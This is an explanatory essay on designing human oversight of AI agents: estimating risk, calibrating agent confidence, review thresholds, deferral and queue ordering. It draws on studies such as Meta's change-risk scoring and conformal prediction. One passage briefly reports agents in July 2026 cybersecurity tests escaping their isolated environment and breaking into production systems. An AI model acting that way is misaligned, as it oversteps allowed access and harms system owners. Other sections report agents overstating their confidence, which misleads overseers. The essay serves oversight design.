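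The value of an answer also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about scheduling shared rides, one vehicle had to return by 10:00. If the agent knew only the records, missing this fact could make its route 35% longer than necessary, but less than 1% longer once it knew the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride showed the opposite pattern, making no difference alone but a 14% difference in combination with the other facts. The six values in the example can be added together because the decisions are unrelated. When several requests come from the same project, one answer can change the value of the others, so the designer should recalculate them after each answer.

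### How far to trust an agent's confidence

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the agent how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the decisions it rates at 80% turn out right, but agents are usually overconfident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%.

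| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Success rated above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

These estimates are too high and barely separate good changes from bad ones. When the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. For Claude, the last column rose to 64%, although with 100 tasks that could be chance. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad changes.

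Those models date from late 2025, but later models have also been overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026), which asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, found average predictions 13 to 41 points too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that turned out to be well posed and still open, it estimated its chance of success at 62% on average, but it settled only nine (10%). Part of that gap may come from the selection, because choosing problems by the model's own estimates favors those where its estimate is too high.

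The mathematical estimates were still useful for ranking. A success received a higher estimate than a failure 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. These proportions are rough because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that, for agents that decide when to ask for clarification, confidence helps to rank decisions, but a designer must recalibrate it before using it as a probability.

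Recalibration means replacing the agent's stated number with its success rate in past cases. If an agent rated 200 refunds at 95% and 170 were right, p for the next such refund is 15%, three times what the agent's number implies. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, recalibrating GPT's estimates cut their average error, measured across groups of similar estimates, from 42 points to one. But this doesn't help the operator choose which changes to read. If good and bad work receive the same estimates, recalibration gives nearly every change the same p, and the operator learns only that the agent fails about two times in three.

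Training may improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. In two text-based simulated worlds, the model's confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and the model completed as many tasks as before. It got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not clearly better at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one, which an operator choosing between two drafts would need.

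### Second opinions and past mistakes

A second model can give another estimate of p. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the wording of the first model's answer. On a large multiple-choice exam, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did in 12 of 15 model pairs.

Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a decision is safe, because models make many of the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another. More accurate models had more of their errors in common. Shared errors also weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian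 Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began, whether a task would succeed, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. A designer who skipped review whenever the three models agreed would have skipped it for most of the failures.

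Records of past mistakes are better evidence, because they contain outcomes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes how engineers at Amazon's Prime Video started from 377 incident reports and traced them to the code changes responsible. A language model extracted the references, and experts checked the links from 2024. About 5% of changes released to customers had led to a reported incident. At Meta, about two changes in 1,000 cause an outage, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026). The two companies count different things, but a 25-fold difference is a good reason not to use another company's estimate of p.

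An organisation's record of corrections is also incomplete, because operators correct only the decisions they look at. A type of decision that nobody reviews will have no corrections on record, even if many of those decisions are wrong. Random audits can fill this gap.

### Meta's risk score for code changes

Meta uses its incident records to estimate p. Its Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a diff, Meta's term for a proposed code change, is to cause a serious incident. The first version was a statistical formula with about a dozen inputs, such as the number of files changed and the author's experience with them. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a language model trained on past changes and their consequences, and checked how many past incidents each version would have caught.

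| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 85% | 89% |

Holding back the riskiest 10% of changes catches 42% of incidents, compared with 10% if the changes were picked at random. Suppose engineers submit 100,000 changes, of which 200 would cause an outage. The riskiest 10,000 contain about 85 of these, or one in every 118 flagged changes. A flagged change is about four times as likely as an average one to cause an outage, but more than 99% of flagged changes are still harmless.

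Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, which were periods, such as holiday shopping weeks, when engineers could not release changes. Meta (2025) reports that engineers released more than 10,000 low-risk changes during one event in 2024, with "minimal production impact". It does not give the number of incidents, but an average batch of that size would cause about 20.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes skip human review altogether. It combines the risk score with fixed checks and a language model that reads the code. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. For the most trusted sources of automated changes, the safest half by risk score can qualify, while the default for changes written by people is the safest 5%. Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production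 incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so their incident rate should be low if the score works. The comparison supports the ranking, but it can't show how many errors a human reviewer would have caught in the same changes. A footnote is more informative on that point because it describes an expert examination of the incidents. The experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, which would make r close to zero for those changes.

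### What a reviewer would catch, and what it would cost to miss

The Diff Risk Score estimates only p. The closest thing to direct evidence for r is a randomised trial that Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. They ran it for five weeks on the riskiest 5% of Meta's changes, assigning an extra expert reviewer to about half of 15,794 changes and warning authors who tried to release without approval. Reviewers made 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Almost 10% more changes had a final version below the high-risk threshold, while the time from publication to release grew by less than 0.5%.

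This shows that extra review affects what people do with risky changes. The trial did not measure incidents, so it can't show how many the extra review prevented. The final risk score is a doubtful substitute, since an author might lower it by splitting up or rewording a change without removing the fault. Some of the abandoned changes may have been sound, and those count as wrong corrections. An organisation could measure its own r by planting errors, and its rate of wrong corrections by counting the sound decisions that operators overrule.

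The form of a request affects both r and the service time. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of each code change that had most influenced the risk score. In changes that had caused real outages, the highlights covered the faulty lines 54% of the time, and a reviewer who read only the highlights would read 26% of the changed lines. In the example, reading only the highlights would cut the review from 25 minutes to about 6.6 and r from 0.5 to about 0.27. The value of the review would fall from $300 to about $160, but its value per minute would double to about $25, and it would fit into the 14 spare minutes. This assumes that people read highlighted code as carefully as before, which nobody has tested here.

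L is often the hardest number to state exactly, but a rough figure is enough. In the six decisions, the largest loss is 2,000 times the smallest, while the largest p is only 25 times the smallest. An organisation can therefore sort actions into a few classes, such as losses of about $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and get most of the order right. It should settle the classes in advance, since reviewers disagree about risk. The figure should be the loss that remains after somebody has noticed and repaired the damage, so an action that takes a minute to undo belongs in a low class. Krentsel and colleagues add that a designer can reduce the loss by limiting how many users and how much data a change can affect, and for how long.

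### Learning the ranking from an operator's choices

A designer can also skip the separate estimates and learn the ranking from what an operator chooses to look at. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, did this with robots. The operator first managed four robots, few enough to watch all of them, and took control of whichever one seemed to need it most. From these choices, a program learned to give each robot a score, on the assumption that:

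probability of choosing a robot = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all robots

The operator then managed twelve robots, and the program switched them to the one with the highest score.

The formula compares the robots with each other. An operator may leave a robot alone because it is doing well or because another robot is in worse trouble. Swamy and colleagues also trained a simpler program that treated every neglected robot as not needing help. They tested both programs in a simulation where it was known which robot's results would improve most if the operator took over. That improvement is the value of review before subtracting its costs. The simpler program picked the correct robot 32% of the time, and the comparative one picked it 79% of the time.

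Twelve people then tried the system in a video game, guiding robots past hazards to a goal. Their robots did significantly better when the program chose for them, and they rated the task easier (4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9). In a pilot, the program only highlighted its suggestion and left the choice to the operator, which tended to confuse people.

Four numbers described each robot: two for its position, one for its direction and one for its health. A software agent's request may come with pages of text, in which many more details could matter. The method also copies the operator's habits, so someone who always opens the most urgently worded request will train a program to prefer urgent wording. Robot fleets also remain difficult to supervise. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on coordinating them, notes that no universal measure reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will still be sound once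 the robot starts to carry it out.

### How a wrong estimate reorders the queue

If every p in the example were really twice as high, every value per minute would double and the order would stay the same. But overconfidence doesn't usually change every p by the same factor. If agents overstate their chances of being right by 15 points across the board, near the low end of what *Blind Spots* found, the probabilities of rare errors grow the most in proportion.

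| Decision | Value per minute | Value per minute if each p is 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| D: time zone | $190 | $247 |
| A: supplier | $80 | $320 |
| E: code change | $12 | $27 |
| B: release note | $9 | $12 |
| F: refund | $6 | $15 |
| C: database | $4 | $34 |

The database rises from last place to third, so an operator with an hour to spend would now review it instead of the code change. The order of the agents' confidence has not changed. Confidence that is good enough for ranking decisions by p may therefore still produce the wrong ranking by value.

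A mistake in L can do as much damage. Suppose the bank could recall most of a wrong supplier payment, so the real loss is $2,000. The value of reviewing the payment then drops from $80 to $8 per minute, and the best use of the half hour is to review D, E and B, which avoids $508. An operator who still believed the loss was $20,000 would review D, A, B and F and avoid $306.

A designer can find the errors that matter by checking how far each estimate must move before the ranking changes. The database deletion ties with the code change if its p is 6% instead of 2%. Among 50 past deletions, that is the difference between three bad ones and one, which could easily be luck. When two requests are that close, reviewing both may be quicker than improving the estimate of p.

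### Fixed rules for actions that nobody can undo

The score becomes unreliable for losses that are very rare and very large. Suppose an agent has deleted 1,000 databases without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If a disaster would cost $10 million, the expected loss from the next deletion could be anywhere from almost nothing to $30,000, so the deletion could belong at either end of the queue. The organisation would need many thousands more deletions to find out which.

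Expected loss also treats one loss of $10 million as equal to 10,000 losses of $1,000. A large company that makes many such decisions can accept that, but the first large loss may put a small company out of business before it benefits from the time it saved elsewhere.

Such actions need a fixed rule as well as a score. For example, a rule might prevent an action from going ahead by default, however confident the agent is, if nobody can undo it and it could cost more than a set amount. RADAR has similar rules. It sends changes to open-source code and to code covered by American financial-reporting law to a human reviewer, even if their risk score is low. It also blocks particular sources of automated changes that have caused incidents. Krentsel and colleagues suggest also asking a person about any decision unlike those a person has judged before. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds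 below $100 should ask about its first four-figure one.

Some rules need no attention from an operator, because they remove the agent's ability to act. In July 2026, agents taking part in cybersecurity tests escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking access to the network and to production passwords would have contained the incidents. Their paper is a research agenda based on past cases, so it doesn't measure how much harm such rules prevent or how much useful work they stop.

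A fixed rule has to be narrow. If it covers every deletion, including temporary files, the operator will soon approve deletions without reading them. The rule should also require whatever makes the review worthwhile, such as a tested backup or the name of someone who knows the system, because a review with an r of 0.05 stops only one error in twenty. It should apply to totals as well as single actions, because otherwise an agent under a $10,000 payment limit could pay the same supplier $9,000 three times in an afternoon.

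## Setting the cut-off between asking, searching and acting

Ranking requests by value per minute doesn't determine where the operator should stop. That depends on the value given up elsewhere when the operator spends one more minute on a request. An agent should send a decision to the operator only if its value of review per minute exceeds that amount, and otherwise take the default action.

### From a budget to a price

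The six decisions scored earlier were worth $190 a minute (the time zone), $80 (the supplier payment), $12 (the code change), $9 (the release note), $6 (the refund) and $4 (the database). How many pass the cut-off depends on the price set for a minute of the operator's attention.

| Price per minute | Decisions that pass | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | all six | 66 |
| $5 | all except the database | 41 |
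| $10 | time zone, payment, code change | 36 |
| $13 | time zone, payment | 11 |

With a budget of 30 minutes, a price of $10 is too low and $13 leaves 19 minutes unused. No price fills the half hour exactly, because the code change takes 25 minutes and either passes the cut-off or doesn't. With a hundred short requests instead of six, a designer could get much closer to 30 minutes.

The operator's pay sets only the minimum price for their time. At $60 an hour, a minute costs $1, so all six decisions pass and the operator is 36 minutes short. When time is scarce, the price has to rise until the remaining requests fit. A price of $10 a minute is $600 an hour, and if it stays that high for weeks, a second operator would probably cost less than the missed reviews.

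The price also affects how thorough a review should be. For the code change, reading the highlighted parts takes 6.6 minutes and provides about $160 of the $300 in value. Reading the rest would take another 18.4 minutes and add $140, or less than $8 a minute. At a price of $10 a minute, the operator should therefore read only the highlights, even though the full review passes the cut-off.

To find a starting cut-off, a designer can sort last week's decisions from highest to lowest value per minute of the operator's time, then add up the minutes until they fill about 70% of the time available. The value per minute of the last decision that fits is the cut-off. Filling only 70% is safer because waits grow quickly near full load. The designer can then raise the cut-off when the queue grows and lower it when the operator runs out of requests.

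An agent can compare its own decision with a known price without seeing the rest of the queue. It can also turn the price into a level of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that, if an agent's confidence is calibrated and the person it asks is always right, the cheapest rule is to ask whenever confidence is below this level:

cut-off for confidence = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

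If the operator's time costs $10 a minute, a two-minute question costs $20. When an error would cost $80, the agent should ask if it is less than 75% sure, and when an error would cost $2,000, that cut-off rises to 99%. If the operator catches only half of all errors, the cut-off for the $80 error falls to 50%.

At $5 a minute, the operator would never see the database deletion, so the fixed rule for irreversible actions still has to apply below the cut-off.

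### Sending a fixed share of decisions

Some organisations can rank their decisions but can't put a dollar value on them. They can still choose what share the operator should see and set the cut-off from recent scores. To send 2% of decisions, a designer could take the last 1,000 scores and put the cut-off just below the 20th highest.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used this method for robots that learn from a person's corrections. At each step, the robot calculates a novelty score and a risk score. The novelty score is based on how much several trained versions of its control program disagree about what to do, and the risk score is based on its estimated chance of completing the task. The robot calls for help if either score is above its cut-off. The user picks a share of steps, such as 1%, and the program sets each cut-off so that 1% of past scores were above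 it.

In a simulated task with a budget of 1% of steps, the novelty test triggered calls to the operator at 1.15% of steps and the risk test at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe each rate as roughly within the budget, but together they come to almost 2%. A designer who uses two tests should divide the budget between them.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring onto a peg, and played a memory card game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots called for help 7.9 times on average and completed 9.2 tasks, and the person found 33 pairs of cards. With the better of two older rules, the robots called 10 times and completed 5.1 tasks, and the person found 21 pairs. When people had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks. The study is small, but it suggests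 that a good rule for calling can get more tasks done than constant watching.

Sending a fixed share of decisions to the operator limits how often robots call, but not how long each call takes. Hoque and colleagues found that during training, ThriftyDAgger called less often than either older rule, but the person made about 44 control movements per attempt, compared with 13 and 20 under those rules. The operator's workload also depends on how many decisions the agents make. A 1% share is 50 requests a day if they make 5,000 decisions, and 200 if a new project raises that to 20,000.

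A fixed share also does not adjust to how much is going wrong. On a quiet day, the operator still sees the top 1%, even if it is all harmless. When many things go wrong at once, the recent scores rise and raise the cut-off, so the operator may see no more requests than usual. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the share over time, for example by lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available.

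### Learning to defer, and limits on workload

Setting the cut-off by a share or a price still requires a score for each decision. In learning to defer, developers use past cases and people's decisions on them to train a system to choose which cases to pass to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on programs that decline to answer when unsure. In 2018, Madras and colleagues argued that such a program should also account for how likely the person is to be right.

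The simplest rule is that the program keeps a case if it is more likely to be right than any available person, and otherwise passes it to whoever is most likely to be right. If the program has a 60% chance of being right about a case that people get right half the time, it should keep it. If it has a 90% chance of being right about a case that an expert would get right 98% of the time, it should hand it over.

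This rule has no limit on workload. If one expert is better than the program and every colleague, that expert gets every case. Passing cases to the next-best person once the expert is full doesn't solve the problem, because it can waste the expert's time on cases that others could have handled. Suppose two experts can each take one more case:

| | Chance that Ana is right | Chance that Ben is right |
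|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If case 1 arrives first and goes to Ana, the team can expect 1.55 correct decisions. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises this to 1.80.

DeCCaF, Alves and colleagues' system, makes this kind of assignment for a whole batch of cases. One model estimates the chance that the program is right, and another estimates the chance that each expert is. An optimiser then looks for the best assignment that keeps everyone within their daily limit. The limits can change each day without retraining, so the system still works when an expert is on leave. Some other methods train the program to focus on the cases it is likely to keep, which makes it a poor substitute when the experts are away.

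Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, based on real ones, with a team of nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It beat the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random, and its model of the experts was worse than chance at predicting which of their decisions would be right. Unlike the simulated analysts, real ones also get tired and learn.

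When there is one operator and every review takes the same time, the best assignment is easier to find. The system sends cases in order of how much the operator improves on the program, starting with the largest improvement, until the operator's time runs out. The improvement in the last case sent is the marginal value of the operator's attention, measured in correct decisions.

An operator who receives only the hardest cases will make more mistakes than a colleague who receives easy ones. Alves and colleagues warn that this could distort performance reviews, and suggest giving each expert some randomly chosen cases to allow a fair comparison.

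### Asking often enough to keep errors below a limit

A designer can limit the error rate instead of the number of questions, and let the agent ask as often as it needs to. The KnowNo system in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

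Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot does it. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

The designer sets the cut-off using past examples with known answers. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.8, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. KnowNo would ask if the model gave the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl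 0.35, but not if the model gave them 0.90 and 0.05.

The robot will then choose correctly in at least 85% of new tasks, on average over possible sets of examples, even if the model's confidence is poor. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples a designer might happen to collect. It depends on several conditions:

- the new tasks come from the same mix as the examples
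- the person always gives the right answer
- the text given to the model describes the scene correctly
- the robot can carry out the chosen action

In the kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help on 67% of all tasks. A simpler method needed help on 81% of tasks to choose equally good plans, and a robot that never asked chose the right plan 62% of the time. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the system still met its target but had to ask 86% of the time.

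These help rates would overwhelm an operator with many robots. KnowNo fixes the error rate and lets the number of questions vary, while ThriftyDAgger does the reverse. Neither accounts for how serious each error would be, and an average of 85% could hide much worse results on a rare, dangerous kind of task.

The condition most easily broken is that new tasks resemble the examples. *INSIGHT* (2025), a paper on when robots should call for help, notes that the guarantee no longer formally holds when objects have moved or are new to the robot. The robot's own actions can also change what it faces next. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues deal with this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step of each sequence. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar problem for groups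 of agents, because updating how they act may change the data the guarantee depends on.

Even a change in software settings can make the prediction set miss the right answer far more often than intended. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on a difficult multiple-choice exam, with a target of including the right answer in the set 90% of the time. When they calibrated and ran the models with the same settings, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they calibrated the same models with different settings for numerical precision and temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its top choice, the average on the same questions fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

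The size of the effect varied widely between models and tests, and some mismatches produced larger sets than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that calibrating each combination of settings separately and using the most cautious cut-off restores the guarantee, but the added caution would mean more questions for an operator. A team that switches to a cheaper version of a model should repeat the calibration before relying on the old error rate.

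### Paying for each question

Value-of-information methods directly account for the stakes and the burden of asking a question. In Dong and colleagues' version, a language model estimates the probabilities and simulates the user's possible answers. It repeats the calculation after each real answer, and acts when no further question is worth the burden of asking.

Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives had an advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for them and kept the best one for each condition. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, the scores after subtracting the cost of questions were:

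| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

The method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest question costs. At 0.20, the best policy was never to ask, but the method still asked questions, and their total cost exceeded the value of the answers. This matters for an operator of many agents, whose attention is scarce. A likely cause is that the model overestimated the value of an answer. Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities less reliable for diagnosis, the higher-stakes task.

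They also applied the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. A designer could increase the penalty with each question, and check whether past answers improved results as much as the model had predicted.

### When another search is worth trying

An agent that lacks a fact can often search for it instead of asking or guessing, because the answer may be in the files. In the model Wang and colleagues study, an agent can search the records, ask the operator, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. Their example is an agent that buys supplies for a manager and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in earlier orders.

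Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let s be the chance, before any search, that the records contain the answer, f the chance that one search finds it if it is there, and k the number of searches that have failed.

chance that the next search succeeds = s × f × (1 − f)^k ÷ (1 − s + s × (1 − f)^k)

In the numerical example, s is 0.6 and f is 0.5. Each period of delay costs 1. The operator is available in half of the periods, so an answer takes two periods on average, and the operator's time costs another 1. A successful search by an agent that has already asked therefore saves 3. Each search costs 0.1.

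| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving from searching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

An agent with nothing else to do while it waits for the operator should keep searching until five searches have failed. After that, another search is unlikely to save enough to justify running it.

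Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent needs only two thresholds, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching after it has asked. The threshold for asking depends on the penalty for interrupting the operator. If the penalty is below about 1.6, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. It should search once before asking if the penalty is 3, three times if it is 8, and six times if it is 60. Six is one more search than it would make if it had already asked, because finding the answer before asking avoids the interruption.

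### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. If the purchasing agent still has to calculate the full cost of each supplier's offer, it can do that while the manager answers. Searching the old orders first would delay the calculation. An agent that has finished everything else loses nothing by searching first.

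They illustrate this with a simpler case, in which there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer and one search is enough to find out. The operator is again available half of the time. A search costs 0.1, while an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1. Working through the possible outcomes gives these expected total costs:

| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
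| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, but no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

The agent with no other work should search first, and the agent with one period of work should ask first. If the operator is busy, the second agent searches while it waits and withdraws its question if it finds the answer. In the last row, the agent must stop searching once it asks, as some software requires, so it does better by searching first.

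Letting the agent withdraw its question therefore lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance that the operator has to answer from 50% to 75%. The agent finishes sooner, which reduces the total by 0.75, and searches less, which reduces it by 0.05. The extra interruptions add 0.50 and the extra answers add 0.25.

Asking first saves about 1% but requires 50% more answers from the operator, and the saving depends on estimating the harm of an interruption correctly. If that harm were 1.1 instead of 1, asking first and searching first would do equally well, and if it were any higher, the agent should search first. A designer who underestimates the harm will build agents that ask too soon and will believe that they are efficient.

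In a wider set of cases where agents can search repeatedly, adding one unit of other work raised the best expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings. Allowing withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, but raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of them. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer and successful search is correct, and that the agent never acts on a guess. A real agent may find an outdated order, or may do better by guessing and fixing the work later.

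An agent may ask few questions because it searches the records carefully, because it wastes hours searching for facts that only the operator knows, or because it guesses. A low number of questions is therefore not enough to show that agents use the operator's attention well. A better measure combines the time taken by searches, interruptions and answers with the harm from delays and mistakes.

### How language models choose between acting and asking

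An agent built on a language model may have its own tendency to ask or act, regardless of how the designer wants to balance the two. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models, using records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would rate a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

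Each model also received a simple rule for the case and the rule's accuracy, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with a good credit score. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the rule's accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would pass half of its decisions to a person. The last column shows the ratio of costs that would justify that level.

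| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half of the time | Cost of an error relative to asking that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

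The levels above 100% come from fitting a straight line to the results. They mean the model would usually ask even when a prediction was certain to be right. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the correct level is 75%. GPT-5-mini would then act on many decisions it should pass to the operator, and GPT-5-nano would ask about many it should settle itself. Model size didn't predict the level, so replacing one model with another from the same family could greatly change the number of requests an operator receives.

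DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the rule and measuring how often the model asked. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the average hid large errors. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some kinds of loan and up to 27 points too high for some kinds of comment.

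They then told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking, and let them reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

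Telling Qwen the costs barely helped unless it also reasoned at length. Longer reasoning without the stated costs improved its predictions but also made it ask less often, so its choices between acting and asking did not improve.

Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples that took the stated accuracy, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of asking. Qwen then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which it wasn't trained on. But when they removed the stated accuracy, Qwen's calculations used a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%. On the hotel and loan tasks, its share of correct choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking.

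The training taught the model to apply a cut-off, but not to estimate how often it was right. That estimate has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's record on similar decisions. A designer who has such a record can also use an ordinary program outside the model to compare the agent's accuracy with the cut-off. The program will apply the same cut-off to every agent and won't change when the model does. These experiments covered only yes-or-no choices with known penalties, and most of the models were small or are now old. Newer models may have different tendencies, so an organisation should measure them again whenever it changes the model.

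## Ordering the requests that wait

The cut-off determines which requests reach the operator, but not their order. The order should depend on how much harm a delay would cause, because a valuable review can sometimes wait for weeks, while a minor question may be holding up a customer.

### The highest delay cost per minute of service time

A good simple rule is to answer the request with the highest priority first, where:

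priority = delay cost per minute ÷ service time in minutes

Wayne Smith published this rule in 1956 for jobs that share one machine. Queueing theorists call it the cμ rule because they write c for the delay cost and μ for the service rate, which is 1 divided by the service time.

Suppose three requests are waiting, and each costs money until the operator has finished with it.

| Request | Delay cost per minute | Service time | Priority |
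|---|---|---|---|
| X: correct a price in a live shop | $2 | 10 minutes | 0.20 |
| Y: confirm a delivery address | $1 | 2 minutes | 0.50 |
| Z: approve a code change that holds up a release | $3 | 30 minutes | 0.10 |

The order makes a large difference to the total.

| Order | Calculation | Total delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y (highest delay cost first) | 30 × $3 + 40 × $2 + 42 × $1 | $212 |
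| Z, Y, X | 30 × $3 + 32 × $1 + 42 × $2 | $206 |
| Y, X, Z (highest priority first) | 2 × $1 + 12 × $2 + 42 × $3 | $152 |

Z has the highest delay cost, but answering it first keeps the other two waiting for 30 minutes, which costs $90. Answering it last delays it by only 12 minutes, which costs $36.

To prove that the rule always gives the lowest total, suppose the operator plans to answer request i immediately before request j. Write c for each request's delay cost and s for its service time. If the two are swapped, j finishes earlier by i's service time, which saves c_j × s_i, and i finishes later by j's service time, which adds c_i × s_j. No other request is affected, because the pair takes the same time in either order. The swap therefore lowers the total if c_j × s_i is greater than c_i × s_j, which means that j has the higher priority. Any order that doesn't run from the highest priority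 to the lowest contains a neighbouring pair like this, so a swap can improve it.

Rough estimates of delay cost and service time are usually good enough, because the proof also implies that misordering requests with similar priorities adds little cost. Putting X before Y would cost only $6 more than the best order, while putting Z before X would cost $30 more.

### Where the rule's assumptions fail

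Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, an unfinished textbook that its editors released for teaching, set out the assumptions behind the basic scheduling problem. For an operator's queue, they amount to these:

- all the requests are there at the start
- no request has a deadline
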